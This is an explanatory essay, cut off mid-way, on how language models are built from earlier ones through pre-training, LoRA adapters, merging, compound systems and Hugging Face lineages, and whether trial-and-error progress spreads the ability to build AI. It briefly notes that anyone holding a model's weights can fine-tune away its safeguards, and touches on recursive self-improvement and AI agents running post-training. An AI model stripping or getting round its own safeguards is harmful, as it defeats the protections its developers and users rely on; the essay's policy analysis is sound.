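# How AI systems are built from earlier ones by trial and error, and how this spreads the ability to build them

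## How an AI model is made, and why the ability is said to spread

Developers build most new AI systems from older ones. They take a working model, or the code and published methods behind it, change something, test the result, and keep the change if performance improves. Many people in AI research and policy argue that if building AI is mostly reuse and trial and error, the ability to build it will spread quickly to many developers, which would speed up progress and make the technology harder to control.

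Whether that follows depends a good deal on how developers make these systems and which steps are expensive. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### From random numbers to a working assistant

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and on the architecture, a fixed plan for which numbers are multiplied together and in what order. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

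Nearly all current language models use some version of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. In a guest lecture at Georgia Tech, Karamcheti (2025) said the transformer is appealing because cheap text exists in massive amounts and the architecture is a simple way to process it on many chips in parallel. *How did large language models get that way* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut, likewise traces much of the models' growth to the transformer and to pre-training, the first and longest stage of training.

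Before pre-training the weights are random, and so is the output. The developer then runs an enormous body of text through the model and checks, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty for poor predictions is the loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) has the same formula turned round, as a sum of log probabilities to maximize.) If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is about 0.69. At one in a hundred it is about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm works out which way to nudge every weight so that the loss falls slightly, and the cycle repeats.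 Nobody programs in grammar or chemistry. Some of both ends up in the weights because it helps to predict text.

All this takes compute, meaning the amount of calculation, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in money spent on chips. Nanochat, released in October 2025 by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, is an example at the low end. It is a complete recipe for a small chatbot, in about 8,000 lines of code. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that four hours on a rented machine with eight Nvidia chips, for about $100, produces a model that can more or less hold a conversation. That takes around $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, with pre-training taking the largest share. The user sets only the number of layers in the model, and the code calculates the learning rate, the width and the other settings, relying on the results of other people's experiments.

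Pre-training produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 guide to the later stages, describes as "knowledge without behavior". If a base model is given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, since text on the internet often does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "post-training" for everything that turns a base model into something useful.

The usual first step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data for a chosen purpose. Here the data are instructions paired with good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the version that made ChatGPT possible, people supply the scores indirectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how people rank several answers to the same prompt, the developer trains a second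 model to predict those rankings, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Companies usually repeat this process, updating the rankings, the test prompts and the scoring model.

For mathematics, programming and similar tasks, a program can score the model's answers. Suppose the model produces sixteen answers to one problem and the scoring program accepts four. Training adjusts the model's weights so that answers like those four become more likely. If the program accepts none, training has no accepted answer to make more likely, which is why *What Broke & Why* describes reinforcement learning as reshaping what a model already produces.

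The starting model matters a lot, so a training recipe that anyone can read may do nothing without the right weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment, OctoThinker, in which researchers applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to two families of models. Alibaba's Qwen became much better at reasoning, but Meta's Llama did not improve at all. The difference was due to whether the base model already showed some self-correction, not to its size or architecture. Many developers now prepare models for reinforcement learning with a "mid-training" stage, typically 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected mathematics, science and code.

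Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, but developers keep building around the model. They put standing instructions before the user's text, connect tools such as a search engine or a way to run code, and let the model work in a loop where it acts, receives the result and acts again. A model in such a loop is called an agent. None of this needs further training, and an outsider can do most of it too. Developers check whether a change helped by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by a large international team of researchers, improvements come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more compute while they produce an answer.

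### Who gets to hold the weights

The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text and get text back. Other developers publish their models' weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture, distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight models, while OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, is open source. Some open weights come with conditions; the license for Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, requires a separate agreement from large businesses that sell access to it.

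The fast.ai essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that a person who has a model's weights can do far more with it than a person who can only use it through a restricted API, even if both get the same answers. The person with the weights can fine-tune the model for any purpose, including removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

*Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* uses "artifact" for any product of AI research, such as a trained model, training code, a dataset or an algorithm, and "diffusion" for the moment when someone acquires an artifact that already exists. Someone who downloads a model has acquired an artifact, but the argument depends on whether they have also come any closer to being able to *make* one.

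### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers make new systems mostly from existing parts.
2. They improve them mainly by trial and error, and not by theory that few people command.
3. What one developer finds, others can reuse cheaply.
4. AI systems increasingly run the trials themselves.

Hence more developers can reach a given level of capability, progress speeds up, and control weakens.

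Reuse lets a newcomer build on what others have found without repeating their work. If improvement comes from trial and error, the newcomer also doesn't need a rare theorist, and may not need many staff if AI agents run the experiments. Progress should be faster when more people are experimenting and each can use everyone else's results.

There is something to point to for each premise. The OctoThinker researchers themselves started from Qwen and Llama, two models that other people had built. Karamcheti presented the craft of building language models as "folk knowledge", the sort of thing people pick up by building. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) credits open research with making training data, recipes and half-finished models easier to get, although it also describes the pipelines as more and more elaborate. As for AI running the trials, Import AI (2026), a newsletter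 by Jack Clark of Anthropic, reported in August that a system from the startup Intology had beaten the human baseline on PostTrainBench, a benchmark on which AI agents do the post-training of a model. It needed huge amounts of compute to do so. (Taken to its limit, with an AI designing its own more capable successor, this becomes recursive self-improvement.)

Other publications address the claim that this spread weakens control. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), Kembery observes that most plans for governing AI assume a few famous companies with closed weights and large clusters of chips that a government can find. Kembery then lists developments that undermine this assumption: small models, hidden models, models that gain abilities from added tools, decentralized training, and open weights. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight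 models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### "We have no moat"

The best-known statement of the argument is a memo that a Google engineer circulated inside the company in spring 2023, warning that Google and OpenAI were both losing to outsiders. The memo leaked, and on 4 May Patel and Ahmad (2023), of the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The next day, Daniel (2023) named the engineer as Luke Sernau in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*. The investor Warren Buffett uses "moat" to mean a durable advantage that keeps competitors out, such as patents or a high cost of entry.

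Sernau's evidence was a timeline. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, but did not release the weights to the public. About a week later somebody leaked them. By 12 March a programmer had LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, though too slowly to be useful. A day later Stanford released Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and another programmer's code could do that fine-tuning within hours on a single consumer graphics card. Vicuna followed on 19 March and cost $300 to train. Berkeley's Koala followed in April and cost $100. People who compared Koala with ChatGPT preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that the barrier to entry had fallen from a major research organization's whole output to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop".

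Much of the cheapness came from a technique named LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Take a block of weights $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and learns two thin blocks, $B$ with 8 columns and $A$ with 8 rows, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

That means 65,536 numbers to learn, 256 times fewer. Sernau stressed that such updates stack, so one person can add instruction-following and the next can add dialogue on top without anyone paying for a new pre-training run. He also argued in the memo that secrecy would not protect Google, because its researchers kept leaving for other companies and took what they knew with them.

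Patel and Ahmad said in their introduction that they disagreed with the memo, as did other researchers they had asked. The timeline shows some of its weak spots. Nearly every project listed began with weights that Meta had paid to pre-train. The main exception is a set of models that the chip company Cerebras trained from scratch. Vicuna was trained partly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, which is a case of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The claim that Vicuna matched Google's chatbot relied on grading by GPT-4, a method that Sernau called suspect.

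Even so, RedMonk's *AI is for Tinkerers* (June 2023) quoted the laptop line in praise of amateur developers. It replaced Sernau's "they", which meant the open-source community, with "OpenAI has", largely reversing the point. The open-weight models that Lambert lists as most important since then come from companies, including Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and, in August 2025, OpenAI.

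### "Is the cat out of the bag?"

A more recent version concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can act on its own, develop new technology and in principle upgrade itself. On 24 April 2026 Sourbut posted *Is the Cat Out of the Bag?: Who knows how to make AGI?* on the forum LessWrong, adapting an April 2025 memo to AISI, the British government's AI safety body. Sourbut argues that soon after someone can make powerful AI, practically anyone might be able to.

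Part of the case is that quite simple code, crudely imitating evolution in a large simulated world, might produce general intelligence. Only the price of compute rules this out today, and if that price keeps falling for decades, people could eventually blunder into AGI. Sourbut expects better ideas to produce AGI well before then, and thinks the range of plausible designs is already narrow. For instance, to keep a model on track over a long task, a developer would probably try some mix of summarizing earlier text, an external memory, longer training runs and a few other known methods.

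Sourbut supports this by recalling that a plausible route to general autonomous AI was in view by 2021, and that later advances such as chain of thought (having a model write out its reasoning) were predictable in outline. In this account, finding the working details was "merely" a matter of experimenting. This is one person's memory of having been right, and Sourbut has never worked on building frontier models. The route may have been plain even to outsiders, or Sourbut, as an outsider, may never have had to find out how much work the experimenting takes.

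What speeds the spread? The post ranks the causes, very roughly, from the largest effect down:

1. theft, leak or deliberate release of pre-trained models and training algorithms
2. distillation through an API, with or without permission
3. the falling price of compute
4. growing stocks of data from sensors and records, some of them cheap or public
5. technical details that researchers share in papers and blog posts
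6. conversation and rumor at conferences and elsewhere
7. experts who move between projects

The order is not based on measurements, but it is striking that published research comes only fifth and that the departing staff who worried Sernau come last.

Sourbut adds that none of this is inevitable. Tight security could slow some of these channels, and a few buyers hoarding chips could stop or reverse the fall in compute prices. Followers can catch up about as soon as they can spend comparable capital, "or even sooner", but this is still expensive. The most important caveat, in a footnote, concerns AI systems that help to develop AI. Such help might come to dominate progress, but Sourbut leans towards thinking that compute for experiments, along with environments for models to learn in, is the tighter limit. If so, widespread know-how would not be enough without the means to run the trials.

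The four premises are not equally disputed. Hardly anyone denies that developers build from existing parts, but people disagree about whether the most expensive part, a strong pre-trained model, will stay available to everyone. Critics of the trial-and-error premise mostly accept the description but reply that trials take compute, so the richest developers can run the most of them. People also disagree about how much it helps to have AI systems run the trials when chips are scarcer than researchers. The most disputed premise is that others can cheaply reuse what one developer finds, because having a copy of a finished result does not give them the ability to produce the next one.

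## Building new systems from existing parts

Developers can take different things from an earlier AI system, and some save much more work than others. With a copy of the weights, a developer can skip pre-training entirely, whereas a published paper mostly saves them from having to find out what works. People tend to describe both as building on earlier work.

Say that a new system inherits from an earlier one if its developer used something that exists only because somebody built or ran the earlier one. At least five things fit this definition:

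| What passes on | Example | What the new developer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Alpaca started from Meta's LLaMA | Some further training, often very little |
| Outputs, as training data | Vicuna learned partly from ChatGPT conversations | Weights to train, and the training |
| Code | Anyone can copy and run nanochat | Data and compute |
| A published method | Nearly every language model uses the transformer | Code, data and compute |
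| A place in a larger system | An agent sends requests to an existing model | The parts around the model, and often a fee per use |

In recursive building, developers repeatedly build new systems from existing parts, and each result becomes material or a tool for the next. This is a weaker notion than recursive self-improvement because people may still do all the designing. A derived model is one that starts from another model's weights.

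### Adapters

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the technique behind much of the cheap fine-tuning of 2023. The technique rests on a guess that a few patterns of adjustment, added together in different amounts, describe nearly all of the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, even if the model has billions of them. In linear algebra, such a change is said to have low rank.

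This is why it can be enough to leave a block of weights $W$ unchanged and train only the two thin blocks $B$ and $A$ in $W + BA$. At the start, $B$ contains only zeros and $A$ contains random numbers, so their product is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the developer can add the product into $W$ permanently, and the new model then runs as fast as the old one. Alternatively, the developer can keep $B$ and $A$ in a separate file, called an adapter, and swap it for another when the task changes.

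The developer chooses the rank, which is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. The earlier example used rank 8 for a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. Rank 16 would double the size of the adapter to 131,072 numbers, still under 1% of the block's 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only some of the blocks and cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions would take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35,000. That total includes 350 gigabytes for GPT-3 itself, which the adapters need in order to work.

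Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. On the small and medium-sized datasets typical of post-training, LoRA did equally well if the rank was high enough. For reinforcement learning on math problems, even rank 1 was enough. One explanation is that this kind of training provides little information to store. A right or wrong answer gives about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama has about 3 million numbers to store them in.

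LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning on datasets too large for the adapter, and researchers agree that it does worse when training resembles pre-training. It is therefore an efficient way to redirect what a model has already learned, but not to teach it a great deal more. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that even when the two methods score equally, they leave the weights with very different mathematical structure.

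### Merging

Merging turns several models into one without any further training. In its simplest form the developer takes a weighted average of the models, number by number:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for all the weights of model $i$ and $w_i$ for its share in the mixture.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with the changes instead. Subtract the base model's weights $\theta_0$ from those of a fine-tuned version, and what remains is a "task vector", a record of everything that the fine-tuning changed. A developer can add several of these to the base:

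$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the changes apply. At $\lambda = 1/n$ the result is the plain average again.

Adding task vectors worked well on image classifiers. A model with two task vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%. Subtracting also works. Ilharco and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. The gains were smaller when they used other developers' models. They searched 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, where developers publish models, for useful additions to their own text classifiers, and the best ones raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

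The models in all these experiments had the same architecture and descended from the same pre-trained model. This shared origin matters because two networks that start from different random numbers can store the same feature in different places, so averaging their parameters one by one would mix unrelated ones. Developers would first have to match up the networks' internal units.

Merging can fail even when both models were trained from the same base model. Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in a version trained on mathematics and 0.44 in a version trained on code. The changes are +0.08 and −0.06, which average to +0.01, so the merged weight keeps almost nothing of either change. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tried 22 merges in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, and seven of them performed far worse than even the base model. One merge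 combined the mathematics and code versions of Qwen2.5, which separately scored 84.4% and 81.8% on a benchmark of grade-school math problems. The merged model scored 22.0%.

Lee and colleagues treat the disagreement between specialists as noise that the merge adds to the base model. They measure it as the variance $I$ of the changes (0.0049 for the weight above) and estimate the disturbance as

$$c\,\sqrt{I/K}$$

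for $K$ models, where $c$ is the strength of the merge. High values flagged five of the seven failures and none of the fifteen harmless merges. With the threshold fixed, Lee and colleagues then predicted the outcomes of fourteen more merges and got twelve right. They also offer a repair, which averages first and then removes the changes that are small compared with the disagreement. It brought the Qwen merge back to 81.4%, but on a harder math test the repaired model managed only 30.2%, against 53.6% for the math specialist. The repair mostly gets developers back to about where the base model was.

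Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, explain merging failures differently. They merged 25 groups of eight fine-tuned models. In about two-thirds of the groups, the worst-hit task lost over 30% of its performance, and only one group stayed within 10% of the originals. The damage depended much more on which tasks were combined than on the merging method. Differences in how the models represented their inputs internally predicted the damage, while measures of conflict between their weights hardly did. This is hard to reconcile with the success of a score that uses only weights, but the two teams tested different statistics on different kinds of specialist models, so both may be right about their own cases.

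Lee and colleagues also found a problem for anyone who hopes to pool the work of many developers. They trained one model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. When they trained both further at a higher learning rate, each model got better at its own subject, but merging the two became destructive.

Most developers don't design their models to be merged by others. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged random subsets of twelve public fine-tunes for each of four base models. Of the six methods they tested, only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, reliably beat both the base model and the best single fine-tune, generally by less than 1%. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, many reported gains shrink or vanish when the test requires the merged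 model to use several abilities together. The experiments in *Will it Merge?* (2026) suggest that fine-tunes merge best when the base model already did well on the fine-tuning material.

### Compound systems

Developers can also connect whole models to other software without changing the weights. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), call the result a compound AI system. It has at least one AI model, plus other components that handle data in ways the model did not learn. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), for example, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The parts exchange ordinary text, which rules out a clash like the one in the Qwen merge and lets the developer swap one model for another without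 access to the weights.

Schiestle and Imbrie sort innovations by where they start and where they lead:

| | Leads to a new model | Leads to a new compound system |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a model | Early recurrent networks to the transformer | Language models to RAG |
| Starts from a compound system | AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero; chain-of-thought prompting to o1 | RAG to GraphRAG, which retrieves from a network of linked facts |

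AlphaGo, the Go program with which DeepMind beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network that proposed moves, another that estimated the chance of winning from a position, and a search procedure that looked ahead. DeepMind first trained the networks on games between human experts. For AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, it combined the two networks into one and trained that only on games against itself. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than its predecessor, which it went on to beat 100 games to none. It kept the search procedure, so it is still a compound system by CSET's definition, but with fewer parts. DeepMind had reused AlphaGo's design and the knowledge that it worked, but not its weights or the human games.

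The other case began with chain of thought, originally a prompting trick that made language models better at hard problems. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason this way by default, and released it as o1 in September 2024. The model does better the longer it works, and its reasoning is hidden from users. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a similar model, and a week later Alibaba released one that anyone could download. The method spread even though OpenAI had published neither o1's weights nor a recipe for training it.

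Schiestle and Imbrie conclude from such cases that people outside the top laboratories can contribute to the most advanced models, because anyone with access to a model can experiment with systems around it. Outsiders do seem able to contribute ideas, but in both cases a well-funded laboratory turned the idea into a better model. OpenAI could do this with a prompting trick because it had a strong model to train. Schiestle and Imbrie's example of outsiders changing a model's design is OneGen, which retrieves and answers in one model. It comes from researchers at Ant Group, a large company, and Schiestle and Imbrie had not yet seen evidence of wide adoption.

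### Three test cases

The economist Brian Arthur argues that inventors make all new technologies by combining existing ones, and that each new technology can become a component of others. He calls this "combinatorial evolution". If he is right, AI is hardly a special case. But the existence of the parts doesn't mean that the ability to build the whole spreads easily. Jet engines combine compressors, turbines and combustion chambers, which all existed earlier, yet only a few companies can make good jet engines.

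Unlike a jet engine's compressor, which a manufacturer has to make anew for each engine, an AI model's weights can be copied for almost nothing. How much this helps a newcomer depends on what they inherit from earlier systems, as three cases show.

A developer can fine-tune an existing model, for example by downloading an open-weight model and training an adapter for legal questions. Nearly all of the new model's weights come from the old one, as does most of its ability. Fine-tuning is the clearest and cheapest case of inheritance, but it is possible only if somebody has released suitable weights.

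**A model trained from scratch on another's outputs.** The developer starts with random weights and trains the model on answers that a stronger model wrote, which is a pure form of distillation. Vicuna doesn't qualify because it began with LLaMA's weights. The new model takes no weights from the older one and may have a completely different architecture. But it wouldn't exist in its present form if nobody had run the older model, so the definition covers it. The developer pays for the whole training run.

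Nanochat is a published recipe for training a model from scratch. Running it produces new weights, so the new model takes only the code and the method from earlier work. The recipe saves most of the experimenting but doesn't reduce the cost of the final training run, which is enormous for a model near the frontier.

All three count as recursive building, as does practically every AI system. This makes it almost impossible to deny the premise that developers make new systems mostly from existing parts, but readers can learn little from that premise about who can afford to make what. A narrower claim, that new models mostly start from the weights of earlier ones, could be false, and researchers can check it against public records.

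### Family trees

Hugging Face lets developers name the model they started from. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models on the site and used these entries to draw family trees. They found 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, so at most about a tenth of the models have a recorded parent of this kind. Many others surely have one that nobody entered. The trees also leave out any model whose developer took only outputs, code or methods from an earlier one.

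The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. IBM's own model has eighteen children. Thirteen are quantizations, copies that store each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller machine. (A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.) The other five are fine-tunes, and all later generations descend from only two of them. Some trees on the site are nearly 40 generations deep.

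Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are by comparing how often various terms occurred in the descriptive text that the site stores about each model, including its license, language, task and tags. Related models were more alike than random pairs, but two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If changes were random, each fine-tune would be more like the parent than like the other fine-tune, so Laufer and colleagues conclude that developers tend to change models quickly and in the same directions. However, they compared descriptions of the models, not their weights or behavior. Part of the effect may arise because fine-tunes of the same parent normally share a tag naming it, which the parent itself doesn't have.

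When licenses change between parent and child models, they mostly become more permissive. A child model's license differed from its parent's in about 15% of 320,065 recorded cases. Google's Gemma license, for instance, requires anyone who distributes a derived model to include the license terms. When children of Gemma-licensed models had a different license, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, which don't contain those terms. Some of the developers who changed the license may well be breaking the original agreement, apparently without much concern.

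The models that a model was built from are a useful guide to its performance. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, tried to predict how 2,934 public models would score on six benchmarks. Accounting for which models were derived from which raised the correlation between predicted and actual results by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. We would expect this if most fine-tunes change a model rather little.

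Counting models gives an abandoned experiment the same importance as a model with a million users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues therefore studied downloads in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), using data on 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. When measuring trends, they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading those automatically. They also credited each download of a derived model to the developer of its base model.

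Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. By 2025 they had only a marginal share. Repackaging can't explain the fall, since downloads of a repackaged Llama still count as Meta's. But much of the early shift involved image models rather than language models. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, hobbyists published thousands of adapters for artistic styles. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, now around Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Qwen alone accounted for 14% of downloads of recent models.

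Longpre and colleagues found a new layer of intermediaries between the companies that train base models and the people who use them. Three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. In a sample of the most popular models, quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Merged models fell from 3.8% to 1.3%, so merging plays a small part in what people use, despite all the research about it.

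The download figures seem to contradict the family trees on licenses. Longpre and colleagues report that permissive licenses declined, while more downloads went to models that require attribution or make users accept conditions first. Both trends can be real, since popular base models may come with stricter terms while the people who adapt them drop the terms they don't like.

Neither study examines whether adaptation leads to anything new. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) does so for one ability, using data that Laufer and colleagues collected. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text-only models, 50 (0.218%) were vision-language models, which work with images as well as text. Among fine-tunes that could handle images, 94.5% had a parent that already could. Three parents accounted for 48.9% of the fine-tuning links within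 this group. Biologists call it a founder effect when a few early individuals shape a whole population. Cebrian thinks the same happened here, with somebody occasionally building a new vision-language model that many others then adapted.

About 60% of the vision-language models had no recorded parent, but their developers may still have built on existing models. Many such models contain a language model that somebody else trained, and developers fill in the records themselves, so they may leave this out. The numbers do support the conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning rarely gives a model a new kind of input, and that adding one usually takes a separate engineering effort.

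### Dependence on a few base models

One objection to this picture of many developers building on each other's work is that most derived models are small repackagings. They get nearly everything from a few base models that were very expensive to train. If so, the size of the family trees shows how many people can modify a model, not how many can make one.

Much of the evidence supports this. Most models derived from Granite are only compressed versions of it. An adapter has no use without its base model, merging works best when the base model is already strong, and half of the vision-language fine-tunes descend from a handful of original models. The growth of intermediaries is also consistent with this, since they supply convenience rather than capability.

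Still, repackaging matters to the people who use it. Models downloaded in 2025 had a mean size of about 20 billion weights, but the median was only 406 million, barely more than two years earlier. This suggests that most users have modest machines, and compression lets them run larger models. That spreads the use of AI much more than the ability to build it, though the distinction may not reassure someone worried about misuse.

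The objection is also weaker if the few suppliers keep changing. Google, Meta and OpenAI once supplied about half of the models people downloaded, but their share collapsed as others took their place. No single company could have stopped this by withholding its next model, though all of them together could. Developers could then go on indefinitely adapting the weights they already had, but those models would fall further behind the frontier each year.

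To escape this dependence, a developer has to pre-train its own model. Such a model mainly inherits code and published methods, which the family trees leave out. It doesn't contain other people's weights, though those weights can be used to generate training data and as a starting point for cheap experiments.

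## Improvement by trial and error

A developer who pre-trains a model from published code and methods still has to settle many details, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step and which web pages to leave out. Developers can rarely work these out from theory, so they mostly rely on the experiment loop of changing something, testing it and keeping what works. The second premise is that this loop drives progress in AI. There is little doubt that researchers work this way, but it is less clear how much progress the loop produces.

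### The alchemy dispute

Researchers argued about this in public in 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht won an award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well in practice but that researchers understood very poorly.

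Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them, and that inventing new tricks is a proper goal of research. Rahimi and Recht replied in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they had used the word to mean a method that produces practical results, not as an insult.

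The two sides largely agreed on how the field worked but disagreed about whether to worry. The following spring, Rahimi and several collaborators documented examples and proposed remedies in a conference paper. Hutson (2018) covered the paper for the journal *Science* in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* One remedy, according to the news article *Google AI Expert*, was to delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time and test whether the rest still works. Researchers call this an ablation, and it has since produced some of the best evidence on how much the tricks help.

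### A model of blind tinkering

Trial and error can work even when nobody understands the thing they are improving. In many manufacturing industries, each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost per unit by about the same percentage, often around 20%. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) tried to explain this pattern in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. Their model produces it from random changes alone.

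A design has $n$ components, each with its own cost, and the total cost is the sum. ("Cost" can stand for any measure of performance that adds up across the parts and where lower is better.) A change to one component affects $d$ of them: itself and $d-1$ others. Each trial then goes as follows:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs, between 0 and 1, for that component and the others it affects.
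3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the old sum. Otherwise go back to the old ones.

Take a design with a single component, and suppose that a new draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is $c$, the chance of drawing something lower is also $c$. A successful draw lands, on average, halfway between 0 and $c$, so it saves $c/2$. Multiplying the chance by the saving gives the average change per trial:

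$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx -c \cdot \frac{c}{2} = -\frac{1}{2}c^2$$

where $t$ counts the trials. Starting from a cost of 1, the solution is $c = 1/(1 + t/2)$, which after many trials falls as $1/t$. The exact average is $1/(1+t)$, so the shortcut has the right shape but ends up too high by a factor of two. Nine trials bring the average cost down to a tenth, and it takes another ninety to reach a hundredth. Each success still removes about half of what is left, but successes become rarer as the design gets better.

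When $d$ components change together, their new draws must add up to less than their old costs. If the old costs add up to $C$, the chance of this is $C^d/d!$ (for $C$ up to 1). For $C = 0.1$, that is one in 10 with one component, one in 200 with two, and one in 240,000 with four.

Good draws may also be rarer than this. McNerney and colleagues use a number $\gamma$ for the difficulty of improving a single component: the chance of a draw below $c$ is proportional to $c^\gamma$, so $\gamma = 1$ is the even spread assumed so far and higher values are harder. The chance of success is then proportional to $c^{\gamma d}$, while the saving from a success is still proportional to $c$. Hence

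$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx -K c^{\gamma d + 1}, \qquad \text{so that eventually} \qquad c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on the design. With $\gamma = 1$, this means:

| Components that a change affects ($d$) | Cost reduction from doubling the trials | Trials needed to halve the cost | Trials needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
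| 2 | 29% | 4 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 16% | 16 times | 10,000 times |

The typical industrial figure of 20% corresponds to $\gamma d = 3$. The number of components, $n$, does not appear in the exponent. A design with a thousand parts takes longer to start improving, but in the long run it improves at the same rate as a design with ten, provided that each part affects equally few others. Trial and error therefore works well when parts can be changed without affecting many others.

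In real designs, some components affect more of the design than others do. A component can improve when somebody changes it or another component that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. Eventually the component whose easiest route is slowest holds back the whole design. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-component design with one such bottleneck, and its cost stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply. When four components tied for slowest, the cost fell smoothly. A history of rare breakthroughs therefore doesn't prove that a design improved by anything more sophisticated than trial and error.

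### Trials in AI research

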